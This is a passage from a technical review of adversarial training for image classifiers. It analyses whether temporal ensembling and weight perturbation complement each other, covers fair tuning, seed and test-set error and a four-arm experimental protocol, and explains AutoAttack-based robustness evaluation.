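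At the best checkpoint, the two methods separately gain 1.95 and 2.39 points. Their interaction is −1.71 points, where −1.95 would mean complete overlap, so 88% of the smaller gain disappears when they are combined. The remaining 0.24 points are about as large as the variation between runs, so they are weak evidence that the combination is better than the stronger method alone.

Measuring the gains as shares of errors leads to the same conclusion. The prediction drops from 56.27% to 55.46% for the last checkpoint and from 52.38% to 52.29% for the best checkpoint, but the combination is still well below the prediction in both cases.

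The best-checkpoint comparison is the better test of whether the methods complement each other, because a large negative interaction at the last checkpoint was almost certain in advance. Plain training loses 5.40 points between its best and last checkpoints, and each method alone beats plain training's final score by more than that. Adding the two gains therefore counts much of that loss twice. Even if the combination had reached the additive prediction of 52.38% at its best checkpoint and then lost nothing, it would have finished 3.89 points below the additive prediction for the last checkpoint. This double counting accounts for about two thirds of the −5.81-point interaction at the last checkpoint.

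These results also show why papers should not report a single average effect for each method. Clinical researchers often measure a treatment by comparing all the patients who received it with all those who did not, whatever else they received. Walter and Belo warn that this can mislead when treatments interact. At the last checkpoint, temporal ensembling added 6.31 points to plain training but 0.50 to MLCAT-WP. The average of 3.4 points understates the gain for someone who uses neither method and overstates it for someone who already perturbs the weights.

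### The same mechanism or the same ceiling

The negative interaction could arise because the two methods do the same thing, or because they work in different ways but run into the same limit. Van Deun and colleagues list this kind of saturation among the causes of a less-than-additive effect, and the CIFAR-10 figures fit it well.

Suppose no remedy can raise a ResNet-18 trained on this data above 50.59% accuracy under AutoAttack. At the last checkpoint, plain training is 7.95 points below that ceiling. Temporal ensembling alone closes 79% of the gap, and MLCAT-WP alone closes 92%. If each closed the same share of whatever gap the other left, the combination would finish 0.13 points below the ceiling, at 50.46%, which is the accuracy Hameed and Buesser measured.

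The agreement is not evidence for this ceiling, because 50.59% was chosen to make the calculation work. The value is plausible, though, since none of the four arms scored above 50.7%. The same four scores could therefore come from two methods that duplicate each other or from two independent methods that each nearly reach the ceiling alone. The difference doesn't affect whether to use both methods, but it matters for explaining robust overfitting, and telling the two cases apart requires measuring what happens to the training images.

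### Early stopping as a third method

Testing early stopping needs no extra training runs, because every run produces both a best and a last checkpoint. The four arms therefore give eight configurations, which cover every combination of temporal ensembling, weight perturbation and early stopping.

| Training method | Gain from early stopping (points) |
|---|---|
| Plain training | 5.40 |
| Temporal ensembling | 1.04 |
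| MLCAT-WP | 0.47 |
| Both | 0.21 |

Early stopping helps less as the other methods reduce the late fall in robust accuracy. Used separately, the three methods gain 5.40, 6.31 and 7.32 points over the last checkpoint of plain training, which add up to 19.03. All three together gain 8.03 points, 11 fewer than that sum.

The full stack scores 50.67%, which is 8.03 points above plain training at the end of the run but only 2.63 above plain training stopped at its peak. Hardly anyone should deploy the end-of-run model, since saving the best checkpoint takes almost no extra work. The 2.63 points are the gain from adding two training methods to a sensible baseline, and MLCAT-WP alone provides 2.39 of them.

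The credit that each method receives also depends on the order in which someone adds them:

| Order | First gain | Second gain | Third gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping, MLCAT-WP, temporal ensembling | 5.40 | 2.39 | 0.24 | 8.03 |
| MLCAT-WP, temporal ensembling, early stopping | 7.32 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 8.03 |
| Temporal ensembling, MLCAT-WP, early stopping | 6.31 | 1.51 | 0.21 | 8.03 |

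Papers often present a new method as a sequence of additions, like one of these rows. In each row, the component added first looks essential and the one added last looks trivial. Early stopping supplies two thirds of the total gain in one order and less than 3% in another. A single sequence shows what the last component adds to the rest, but it cannot show how important each component is.

### CIFAR-100 and SVHN

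Temporal ensembling did not work on SVHN in Hameed and Buesser's runs, so those runs provide little evidence about whether the gains from two effective methods add up. When one method gains nothing alone, adding the two gains predicts the same score as the other method alone. The experiment can still show whether temporal ensembling helps or harms weight perturbation.

The failure probably reflects the training schedule more than the dataset. Dong and colleagues trained on SVHN for 80 epochs with a cosine learning rate schedule starting at 0.01, and temporal ensembling raised the final AutoAttack accuracy from 38.24% to 50.61%. This difference fits Hameed and Buesser's own explanation of the failure, that the network was already confident when the penalty began. A fairer test of the combination on SVHN would start the penalty earlier.

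The original papers on the two methods give a rough idea of how much combining them could improve robustness on each dataset. The table shows each method's separate results for a ResNet-18 under AutoAttack.

| Dataset | Temporal ensembling, best | MLCAT-WP, best | Temporal ensembling, last | MLCAT-WP, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50.59% | 50.70% | 49.62% | 50.32% |
| CIFAR-100 | 26.30% | 25.66% | 25.34% | 25.28% |
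| SVHN | 51.44% | 51.90% | 50.61% | 49.76% |

The two methods finish within a point of each other on all three datasets, though different groups tested them and the SVHN training schedules differed. One would expect such close results if both methods were approaching a limit set by the network and the training images.

On CIFAR-100, plain training in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* ended at 18.41%. Combining that baseline with the final scores in the table gives a rough additive prediction of 32%. A Wide ResNet trained with MLCAT-WP ended at 29.25% in the same paper. For the gains to add up fully on CIFAR-100, a small network would therefore have to outperform this much larger one, which already uses one of the methods.

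The ResNet-18 results also may not apply to larger networks. On CIFAR-10, a Wide ResNet with MLCAT-WP lost only 0.09 points under AutoAttack between its best and last checkpoints, while Dong and colleagues' Wide ResNet with temporal ensembling lost 2.7 points under PGD-10 late in training. If that pattern holds, weight perturbation would leave even less robust overfitting for temporal ensembling to remove in a larger network. Adding temporal ensembling could still raise the network's peak robust accuracy, but only a four-arm test on that network would show whether it does.

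### The combination trains like weight perturbation alone

Hameed and Buesser measured the probability each network gave to the true class and the share of examples with a small loss, to see how the methods affected training. On both measures, the combination behaved like MLCAT-WP alone.

This result fits the view that weight perturbation had already prevented most of the overconfidence that temporal ensembling penalises. If temporal ensembling had been protecting a separate group of hard images, adding it to MLCAT-WP should have changed the network's confidence or moved a visible share of examples from small to larger losses.

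The formulas suggest why weight perturbation would dominate. In the three-class example from the discussion of temporal ensembling, the memorised prediction was 0.57 away from the running average and the unsure prediction was 0.085 from it. The penalty pulls on the prediction in proportion to that distance. If MLCAT-WP keeps the network close to the unsure prediction, the pull from temporal ensembling is about a seventh of what it would be at the memorised one.

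Temporal ensembling does not switch off MLCAT-WP in the way that MLCAT-WP switches off temporal ensembling. In that example, the penalty held the probability of the true class at about 0.53, a loss of 0.63. MLCAT-WP perturbs the weights for any image with a loss of 1.5 or less, so it would keep acting on this image at nearly full strength.

The two measurements are related because cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the true-class probability. A network that becomes less confident will usually also have fewer small-loss examples. Neither measurement identifies the images involved, so two networks could have the same average confidence and the same share of small losses while being unsure about different images.

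A more direct test would use predictions for individual images. The researcher would list the test images that plain training classifies correctly under attack at its best checkpoint but misclassifies at its last, then check which of them each method classifies correctly under attack. If temporal ensembling and MLCAT-WP get mostly the same images right, their effects overlap. If they get different images right but the combination adds few more, something else is limiting the combination. The comparison needs several runs of each arm, because two runs of the same method will also disagree on some images.

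### A related combination that lowered robustness

*Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* includes another four-arm comparison involving MLCAT-WP, although it does not present the results that way. It applies the method to TRADES, which is useful here because the TRADES penalty resembles the one in temporal ensembling. The scores are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under PGD-20.

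| | Best | Last |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 52.29% | 44.43% |
| TRADES | 52.56% | 49.12% |
| MLCAT-WP | 58.48% | 57.65% |
| TRADES with MLCAT-WP | 55.28% | 54.99% |
| Additive prediction | 58.75% | 62.34% |
| Gain over MLCAT-WP alone (points) | −3.20 | −2.66 |

The paper compares the combination with TRADES and reports gains of 2.7 points at the best checkpoint and 5.9 at the last. But the combination scores clearly lower than MLCAT-WP with plain training. A reader who saw only the TRADES results would conclude that the two methods work well together, even though dropping TRADES would have given a higher score.

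PGD-20 tends to overstate MLCAT-WP's robustness, so part of the 3-point loss might disappear under AutoAttack. The comparison still shows that a second restriction on the network's predictions can do harm. But in Hameed and Buesser's CIFAR-10 experiments, adding temporal ensembling to weight perturbation did not lower mean robust accuracy at either checkpoint.

### Boundary examples and clean accuracy

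Hameed and Buesser were also concerned about clean accuracy. They say early stopping, temporal ensembling and weight perturbation all reduce it compared with standard adversarial training. The size of the reduction varies between experiments. Weight perturbation did not reduce clean accuracy in the original MLCAT-WP results, where it was 84.1% at the best checkpoint, against 82.1% for plain training.

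They added boundary adversarial examples, which are perturbed images close to the decision boundary, where the network's predicted class changes. An attack that turns a correctly classified image into a misclassified one has to cross this boundary, so the trainer can collect these examples while generating the usual ones, with little extra computation. Adding them raised clean accuracy without lowering robust accuracy, plausibly because an image near the boundary usually differs less from the original than the final adversarial image does, so training on it interferes less with the classification of clean images.

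This variant changes the practical case for a combined recipe, because it can raise clean accuracy where there are no further gains in robustness. But it also adds boundary examples, so the rise in clean accuracy is not evidence that temporal ensembling and weight perturbation complement each other. Hameed and Buesser also tested boundary examples without temporal ensembling, so the effects can be separated. If clean accuracy rises just as much in that test, the boundary examples explain the gain, and temporal ensembling is still optional.

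Clean accuracy needs its own four-arm calculation, since the two methods' losses in clean accuracy might add up even where their robust gains overlap. For example, if each method lowered clean accuracy by 2 points and the losses added up, the combination would lose 4 points. The extra 2-point loss would not be worth a robust gain of 0.24 points over weight perturbation alone. If adding boundary examples then restored those 2 points, the more useful comparison would be with weight perturbation and boundary examples without temporal ensembling, where boundary examples might add the same 2 points to a higher starting accuracy.

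## Training the arms fairly: tuning, computing cost and repeated runs

In a four-arm comparison, any difference between the arms other than the methods under test distorts the result, because its effect on accuracy is attributed to those methods. Hameed and Buesser gave the temporal ensembling penalty ten times as much weight when they used temporal ensembling alone as when they combined it with MLCAT-WP (300 versus 30 on CIFAR-10, and 3,000 versus 300 on CIFAR-100). They adjusted these weights experimentally but do not report which others they tried. Dong and colleagues used a weight of 30 on every dataset.

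### When to retune a method inside a combination

Someone deciding whether to use both methods should retune them together, since using both at full strength could cause underfitting. The best setting for one method can also depend on the other. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, AWP helped both plain training and TRADES when γ was between 0.001 and 0.005, but the best value was different for each.

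The interaction can be measured only if every arm uses the same settings. Otherwise, the calculation compares a strong penalty used alone with a weak one used in combination. At the best checkpoint on CIFAR-10, the combination beat MLCAT-WP by 0.24 points, so the gains would add up exactly if temporal ensembling alone, at the combination's weight of 30, gained 0.24 points over plain training. Hameed and Buesser measured its separate gain only at weight 300, where it was 1.95 points.

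Dong and colleagues gained about 2.5 points with a weight of 30, which suggests that 30 is not a weak setting. But the same weight may give different strengths in the two groups' code. In both papers, the penalty is a sum of squared differences over the classes, but code often uses the average instead. With an average, a weight of 300 for ten classes or 3,000 for a hundred has the same effect as a weight of 30 on the sum. If Hameed and Buesser's code uses the average, their temporal ensembling was as strong as Dong and colleagues' when used alone, and a tenth as strong in the combination.

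Testing temporal ensembling alone at 30 and the combination at 300 would settle this. These runs would also help explain why the combination trained so much like MLCAT-WP alone, since a weak penalty could produce that result even if the methods did not overlap. The practical finding holds either way, because the combination's 0.24-point gain over MLCAT-WP does not depend on how well temporal ensembling does alone.

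### Equal tuning effort

A combination has more settings to tune than either method alone. With five values for the penalty weight and five for γ, each single method needs five training runs, while a full grid for the combination needs 25. The combination's search space includes the single methods, since setting either strength to zero removes that method. With enough runs, a tuned combination should therefore match the better single method even if the other method contributes nothing.

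Giving every arm the same number of tuning runs is fairer. Nine runs are enough to test nine strengths of a single method, or three strengths of each method in a combination of two. The combination's grid should include strengths below the one that works best for each method alone. Plain training should also get nine runs to tune settings such as the learning rate and weight decay.

The arm with more tuning trials gains an unfair advantage from noise. If every setting were equally good and chance gave each validation score a standard deviation of 0.7 points, which is realistic for 1,000 images, the best of five scores would be about 0.8 points too high on average, and the best of 25 about 1.4. Retraining the chosen setting with new seeds and testing it on new images removes this bias. Although 1,000 images are enough to find a checkpoint, they may be too few to choose between similar penalty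 weights, so tuning needs a larger held-out set or several seeds per setting.

*SORA* (2026), which proposes a form of adversarial training that needs little compute, is a good example of equal tuning effort. For many of the rival methods, the search for settings took at least as long as it did for the new method. On established datasets, the paper used the settings that each method's inventors recommended. The paper also warns that repeated tuning on a few familiar datasets can indirectly overfit their test images, even with a proper validation set, so it adds datasets and networks that researchers had not used for this purpose.

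Thorough tuning takes a lot of computing. Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2023), in *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models*, tested 19,208 configurations in about 50,000 GPU hours. They propose using faster adversarial training methods to predict which settings will work well with slower ones, and found that the results correlated strongly. For robust overfitting, though, the trial runs still need to be long enough. A 50-epoch trial would end before most of the damage occurs, so it would tend to favour penalties that are too weak for a 200-epoch run.

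### When one method fails: temporal ensembling on SVHN

Temporal ensembling failed on SVHN for Hameed and Buesser but worked for Dong and colleagues. The table compares the two set-ups.

| | Hameed and Buesser | Dong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training length | 200 epochs | 80 epochs |
| Learning rate | 0.01, divided by ten at epochs 100 and 150 | 0.01, falling along a cosine curve |
| Start of the penalty | Epoch 90 | Before epoch 80 |
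| Stated penalty weight | 300 | 30 |
| Plain training, final AutoAttack accuracy | 39.97% | 38.24% |
| Temporal ensembling, final AutoAttack accuracy | 39.65% | 50.61% |

Dong and colleagues trained for fewer than the 90 epochs that Hameed and Buesser waited before switching on the penalty. This fits Hameed and Buesser's explanation that the penalty came too late. They also trained on SVHN without data augmentation, which probably let the network fit the images sooner. The starting epoch is the most likely cause of the failure, but the schedules and possibly the penalty strengths also differed, so we cannot isolate its effect by comparing the two papers.

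At the end of training, MLCAT-WP alone reached 49.20% on SVHN and the combination reached 49.89%. Temporal ensembling alone had lost 0.32 points, so the additive prediction was 48.88% and the interaction was +1.01 points. Weight perturbation may have kept the network's predictions less confident for longer, so that the late penalty still had some uncertainty to preserve. But the interaction is less than twice its standard error, and at the best checkpoint the combination scored 0.03 points below MLCAT-WP.

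The SVHN runs therefore show that adding a badly timed penalty to weight perturbation does little harm and might give a small benefit late in training. To test the combination on SVHN with both methods working, researchers should first find a starting epoch at which temporal ensembling works alone, for example by trying epochs 10, 30, 50 and 70 and choosing among them on validation images.

A method can also fail because a single penalty has the wrong weight. NuAT, a single-step training method, scored 50.10% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 but 14.41% on CIFAR-100 in Pan and Yao's benchmark. It limits the difference between the network's outputs for clean and perturbed images with a penalty based on the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. Pan used a similar penalty in another single-step method. With the weight of 4.0 used for CIFAR-10, that method also collapsed on CIFAR-100,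 to 11.2%. Lowering the weight to 1.0 raised the score to 26.6%, and further tuning raised it to 27.15%. Anyone who tested a combination only at the original weight would have concluded that the penalty did not work on CIFAR-100.

### How much the shared recipe matters

The settings that every arm shares can matter more than the method under test. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) compared the settings in 21 earlier papers on CIFAR-10. Training lasted 30 to 300 epochs, with batches of 32 to 256 images. The papers used three values of weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every update.

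Weight decay had a large effect on robustness and almost none on clean accuracy. The table shows results for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10.

| Weight decay | Plain training, clean | Plain training, AutoAttack | TRADES, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87% | 46.43% | not shown |
| 0.0002 | 86.14% | 48.72% | 50.94% |
| 0.0005 | 86.07% | 52.19% | 53.83% |

With equal weight decay, TRADES leads plain training by 1.6 to 2.2 points. The lead grows to 5.1 points if TRADES uses 0.0005 and plain training uses 0.0002, but plain training leads by 1.3 points if those values are swapped. A researcher who copied each method's settings from a different paper could therefore get any of these results. Low weight decay also made robust overfitting start earlier, so a baseline with too little weight decay exaggerates how much a remedy can recover.

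Other default settings, such as the optimiser and batch size, also affect robust accuracy. With a ResNet-18, switching from stochastic gradient descent to Adam lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 48.5% to 44.0%. With a Wide ResNet, raising the batch size from 128 to 512 without changing the learning rate lowered PGD-10 accuracy from 56.6% to 50.2%. Raising the learning rate in proportion to the batch size raised accuracy to 55.5%.

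Pang and colleagues also found that the gains from different settings did not fully add up. With a Wide ResNet, mild label smoothing raised AutoAttack accuracy by 0.55 points and a smoother activation function raised it by 0.51. Together they added 0.82 points instead of 1.06, a shortfall small enough to be noise.

Later work has confirmed that these settings matter but has not produced one best recipe. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2022), in *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, adjusted weight decay at every training step. This improved robustness over the best fixed value by about 10% on CIFAR-10 and 20% on CIFAR-100, in relative terms. Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, found that a lower learning rate helped against attacks prepared on a different model, while a higher one helped against attacks that repeatedly query the target model.

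A shared recipe can also include remedies for overfitting. Pan and Yao include label smoothing and weight averaging in their standard recipe, and argue that this favors no method because it applies to all of them. That would be true only if every method gained equally. Weight averaging alone raised the accuracy of plain PGD training under AutoAttack from 44.33% to 50.49%. If the baseline already includes such remedies, temporal ensembling and weight perturbation have less overfitting left to reduce. Using this recipe is legitimate, but the comparison then measures what the two methods add to label smoothing and weight averaging.

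*DAFA* (2024), which studies differences in robustness between classes, first runs each comparison in the rival method's own set-up. It then runs all the methods in one set-up based on Pang and colleagues' recipe, where only the method-specific settings differ. A result that holds in both cases probably does not depend on the recipe.

### Baselines copied from other papers

Copying a published score saves computation but makes the comparison depend on another group's choices. Sometimes it is unavoidable, as when *Adversarial Training in Low-Label Regimes with Margin-Based Interpolation* (2024) takes one competing method's results from the original paper because no code was available. Pan had a better reason to copy, since all the baseline scores came from Pan and Yao's benchmark and the new method followed the same protocol.

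A shared protocol does not guarantee equal tuning. Pan adjusted the new method's penalty weights for each dataset but used the benchmark scores as published. On CIFAR-100, the new method beat the best competing single-step method by half a point. Some of that lead could come from the extra tuning, especially since the same paper shows how much one badly chosen weight can lower the score.

Two groups retrained a model instead of copying a score that did not match their set-up. Lee and colleagues compared their method with one whose paper gave results only for fast adversarial training and for fine-tuning with extra data, so they trained that method themselves under standard adversarial training. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* reports a new baseline for plain training because the public leaderboard listed a Wide ResNet twice as wide. In Pang and colleagues' runs,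 the wider network scored 1.1 points higher under AutoAttack. AWP's gain in that comparison was 1.4 points, so using the wider network as the baseline could have hidden most of it.

Copied scores are especially risky in a four-arm calculation because an error in any arm changes the interaction by the same amount. If the copied score for one of the single methods is 2 points too low, the interaction is 2 points too high, which could make overlapping methods look complementary. A plain baseline that is 2 points too low has the opposite effect. All four arms should therefore come from one codebase.

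### Computing cost

Temporal ensembling and AWP add roughly 3% and 8% to the time PGD-10 training takes. If MLCAT-WP adds about as much as AWP, combining it with temporal ensembling takes about 11% longer than plain training. Plain training's robustness peaks about halfway through the run, so 11% more epochs would not help it, and comparing these arms at equal epochs is fair.

Some variants need much more computation. Robust Weight Perturbation can nearly double it, in which case plain training for the same number of epochs is too weak a baseline. A better control uses the same amount of computation on something known to help, such as training a wider network or averaging the predictions of two networks. Both also increase the computation needed for each prediction, so a paper should report computation for training and prediction separately.

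Measuring training time can change which method looks best. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, plain PGD training with weight averaging had the highest AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10, 50.49%, and took 7,027 seconds. LIET, a single-step method, reached 49.99% in 2,605 seconds. The half-point gain therefore required 2.7 times as much training time. Memory can matter too. On Tiny-ImageNet, one method needed 21 GB, while plain PGD training needed less than 5 GB, yet the 21 GB method was less robust than several methods that used less memory.

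### Error from seeds

Training the same configuration twice gives slightly different networks, because the random seed sets the initial weights and the order of the images. Over Hameed and Buesser's five runs per arm, the standard deviation of AutoAttack accuracy at the best checkpoint on CIFAR-10 was 0.07 points for MLCAT-WP and 0.10 for the combination. The standard error of the difference between the two means is

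$$\sqrt{\frac{0.07^2+0.10^2}{5}}\approx 0.05\ \text{points}.$$

The 0.24-point gain is more than four times this error. The table shows the same calculation for all three datasets.

| Dataset | Checkpoint | Combination minus MLCAT-WP (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best | +0.24 | 0.05 |
| CIFAR-10 | Last | +0.50 | 0.17 |
| CIFAR-100 | Best | −0.06 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-100 | Last | +0.10 | 0.30 |
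| SVHN | Best | −0.03 | 0.22 |
| SVHN | Last | +0.69 | 0.28 |

Five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so the standard error of 0.05 could be too low. Pooling the spread of all four CIFAR-10 arms gives a standard error of 0.08, and the gain is still three times that. Choosing each run's checkpoint on the test images may also have made the scores more alike than they would be on new images.

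The interaction is much clearer. At the best checkpoint on CIFAR-10, it is −1.71 points, with a standard error of 0.11. On CIFAR-100, it is −1.20 points, with a standard error of 0.23, and it would be −1.14 if the gains overlapped completely. More seeds would not change the finding that the measured gains do not add up, but the change in penalty weight still makes it harder to explain why.

Estimating an interaction generally takes more runs than estimating a simple difference because it combines four means instead of two. If every arm has standard deviation σ and n seeds, the standard error is $2\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ for the interaction and $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ for a difference, so the interaction needs twice as many seeds per arm for the same precision. With σ = 0.2 points, detecting a true difference of 0.24 points between two arms four times out of five takes about eleven seeds per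 arm.

Papers should report standard deviations even when they look negligible. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* omits them because all were below 0.40 points. That is reasonable for AWP's gain of 2.6 points on CIFAR-10. But if two arms each had five runs and a standard deviation of 0.40 points, the difference between their means would have a standard error of 0.25 points, as large as the gain from adding temporal ensembling to MLCAT-WP.

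A mean can also hide a run that failed completely. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, the single-step method ELLE averaged 32.46% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 25.27 over three runs. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would produce those figures. Pan notes that four runs without a collapse are still consistent with a true collapse rate of up to 53%. The results should include failed runs and list the score for every seed.

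Using the same seeds in different arms does not remove this error. Pan found that just adding measurements during training changed which seeds collapsed, because the measurements used up random numbers. Temporal ensembling and weight perturbation change the training path far more, so it is safer to treat the runs as independent.

### Error from the test images

Repeated runs show how much a score varies on one set of test images, but not how it would change on another set. A model with 50% robust accuracy on 10,000 images has a sampling error of

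$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{10{,}000}}=0.5\ \text{points}.$$

This is twice the 0.24-point gain, but much of it cancels when both models are tested on the same images, because only images that exactly one model classifies correctly under attack can affect the difference.

If b is the share of images that only the first model gets right and c the share that only the second gets right, the difference in accuracy is b − c. Its standard error over n images is

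$$\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

Suppose two models disagree in this way on 10% of 10,000 images. The standard error is then about 0.32 points. It would be 0.22 with 5% disagreement and 0.45 with 20%. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate sets of images would give 0.71.

The 10% is an assumption, since Hameed and Buesser do not report results for individual images. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) describes how, in ordinary training, two networks disagree on about as many labels as each gets wrong. That rule cannot be used to estimate the 10%, because it counts differing labels on clean images, not differing outcomes under attack. Pan found that healthy models mostly resist AutoAttack on the same images, with an average Kendall correlation of 0.82. If that correlation was calculated from whether each model resisted the attack on each image, it corresponds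 to about 9% disagreement at 50% accuracy.

The comparison should use all the seeds when each arm has several. For each image, the researcher calculates the share of the combination's five runs that classify it correctly under attack, and subtracts the same share for MLCAT-WP. The mean of these 10,000 differences is the gain, and their standard deviation divided by 100 is the gain's standard error. If any two runs had different outcomes on 10% of images, and both methods were equally likely to classify each image correctly, the standard error would be about 0.14 points. The 0.24-point gain would then be only 1.7 times its standard error.

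At that rate of disagreement, single runs should also vary by about 0.22 points if luck on one image is independent of luck on another. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) supports this assumption for ordinary training on CIFAR-10, finding that after long training, a network that did unusually well on one part of the test set was no more likely to do well on another. Hameed and Buesser's runs varied by only 0.07 and 0.10 points, so either the networks disagreed on fewer images or the five scores were close by chance. The gain on CIFAR-10 is probably real but very small, and per-image results would give a firmer answer.

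### Many comparisons at once

If none of the differences in six comparisons were real and the tests were independent, the probability of at least one passing the usual 5% threshold would be about 26%. A simple correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.83%. In the table of seed errors, the best-checkpoint gain on CIFAR-10 passes this stricter threshold, with a p-value of about 0.3%, but the final gains on CIFAR-10 and SVHN do not, with p-values of about 2% and 5%.

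Hameed and Buesser also report accuracy under PGD-20, clean accuracy, and several variants with boundary examples. Each extra comparison adds another chance of a false success. Choosing one main comparison before seeing any test results avoids most of this problem. For a combined method, the natural choice is to compare its AutoAttack accuracy at the best checkpoint with that of the better single method.

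A distribution-free test does not assume that scores follow a bell curve. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) uses one to check whether one training method consistently ranks above another. The number of seeds limits how low the p-value can go. With three runs per arm, a two-sided rank test cannot give a p-value below 10%, even if every run of one method beats every run of the other. With five runs per arm, the lowest possible p-value is 0.8%, just below the corrected threshold for six comparisons.

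### A protocol

The following protocol takes 36 tuning runs and 20 final runs. At the speed of Pan and Yao's benchmark, training a ResNet-18 with PGD-10 for 200 epochs takes almost four hours. All 56 runs therefore need nine to ten days on one GPU, plus the time for the final attacks.

1. **Fix the recipe.** Use the same network, training length, augmentation and batch size in every arm. On CIFAR-10, Pang and colleagues' weight decay of 0.0005 and batch size of 128 are good starting points. List any label smoothing or weight averaging as part of the baseline.
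2. **Check each method alone.** Confirm that it gives roughly its published gain before adding it to anything. If it does not, look at its starting epoch and strength first.
3. **Tune on validation data.** Set aside at least 1,000 training images, and more if the settings give similar scores. Give each of the four arms nine full-length runs, and keep a record of every setting tried.
4. **Train the final models.** Train plain training, each method alone and the combination with at least five new seeds each. Save two checkpoints from every run: the one with the highest robust accuracy on validation images, and the last.
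5. **Match the settings.** If a method's best strength in the combination differs from its best strength alone, train extra models that use the same strength in both. Use these to calculate the interaction, and the separately tuned models to decide whether the combination is worth using.
6. **Choose the main comparison in advance.** Write down the dataset, attack and checkpoint before testing. Treat everything else as secondary and correct for the number of tests.
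7. **Test all 40 checkpoints in the same way.** Run the same attacks on each one and save the result for every image.
8. **Report enough to repeat the calculation.** Give clean and robust accuracy for every seed, with means and standard deviations. Report the gain over the better single method and the interaction, each with a standard error, along with the search ranges, training time and peak memory for each arm.

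## Attacking the combined model: which robust accuracy to believe

In Hameed and Buesser's CIFAR-10 experiment, MLCAT-WP's best checkpoints beat those of plain training by 5.52 points under PGD-20, but by only 2.39 under AutoAttack. The choice of attack can more than double a method's apparent gain. It can also change which arm ranks first and whether two methods seem to overlap or to help each other.

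### Why measured robustness is an upper bound

Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true value, because a better attack might succeed where the tested one failed. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so nobody can try every combination of changes.

Running several attacks brings the figure closer to the truth, as long as an image counts as robust only when all of them fail. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends using the best attack for each image instead of quoting the one attack with the best average. Let $s_a(i)$ be 1 if the network still classifies image $i$ correctly after attack $a$, and 0 otherwise. Then

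$$\frac1n\sum_{i}\min_a s_a(i)\;\le\;\min_a\frac1n\sum_{i}s_a(i).$$

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports three robust accuracies for the same plain ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The model scored 47.51% under the strongest single attack of four, 46.05% when an image counted only if the model classified it correctly under all four, and 44.28% under AutoAttack.

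A method's measured gain is the difference between two upper bounds on robust accuracy, so it is correct only if PGD-20 overstates robust accuracy equally in both arms. Otherwise, the measured gain can be too large or too small.

### AutoAttack's four parts

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blame many overstated results on PGD's fixed step size and cross-entropy loss. They built AutoAttack from two improved versions of PGD and two attacks that work differently.

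| Part | How it works | What it can catch that PGD on cross-entropy misses |
|---|---|---|
| APGD on cross-entropy | 100 gradient steps that adjust their own size | Perturbations that a badly chosen step size skips over |
| Targeted APGD on the DLR loss | 100 steps towards each of the nine likeliest wrong classes | Perturbations that cross-entropy gradients do not lead to |
| Targeted FAB | Looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the class | Nearby class boundaries that a loss-raising attack fails to reach |
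| Square Attack | Random search using up to 5,000 queries and no gradients | Perturbations that useless gradients hide |

APGD starts with a step of twice the perturbation limit and checks its progress at set points, the first after 22 of its 100 steps. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step and restarts from the best perturbation found so far.

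The loss causes more trouble than the step size. A network gives each class a raw score $z_i$, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities $p_i$. For an image $x$ of class $y$, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}=-(1-p_y)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\ne y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i.$$

If the network is almost certain of the right class, every weight in this formula is close to zero, and computer arithmetic can round the gradient to exactly zero. For example, if the logits are 4, 2 and 0, with the right class first, $1-p_y$ is 0.13. Multiplying all three logits by ten changes no prediction, but it reduces $1-p_y$ to about 0.000000002, which leaves the attack almost no gradient to follow.

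The difference of logits ratio, or DLR, avoids this problem. For a correctly classified image it is

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-z_{(2)}}{z_y-z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(2)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the second- and third-highest logits. It equals −0.5 for both sets of logits in the example. AutoAttack uses a version that aims at one chosen wrong class at a time.

Croce and Hein compared the two improvements on 43 models. Average robust accuracy was 54.84% under the best fixed-step PGD on cross-entropy. Adjusting the step size lowered it to 54.00%, and switching from cross-entropy to the untargeted DLR loss lowered it to 48.53%.

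On an ordinary adversarially trained network, the targeted DLR attack alone gives nearly the same robust accuracy as all four attacks combined. The CIFAR-10 model that Rice, Wong and Kolter released scored 57.00% under APGD on cross-entropy, 53.43% under targeted DLR, 53.83% under FAB and 61.37% under Square Attack. Under all four together it scored 53.42%, one image in 10,000 fewer than under targeted DLR alone. The other three attacks are included mainly in case a network is unusual.

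AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than published for 48 of 49 deterministic models, by more than 10 points for 13 of them. Croce and Hein still call it a minimal test for new defences rather than the ultimate attack. AutoAttack takes up to 1,900 gradient steps per image, plus the queries for Square Attack, so researchers still use PGD to choose checkpoints.

### Gradient masking

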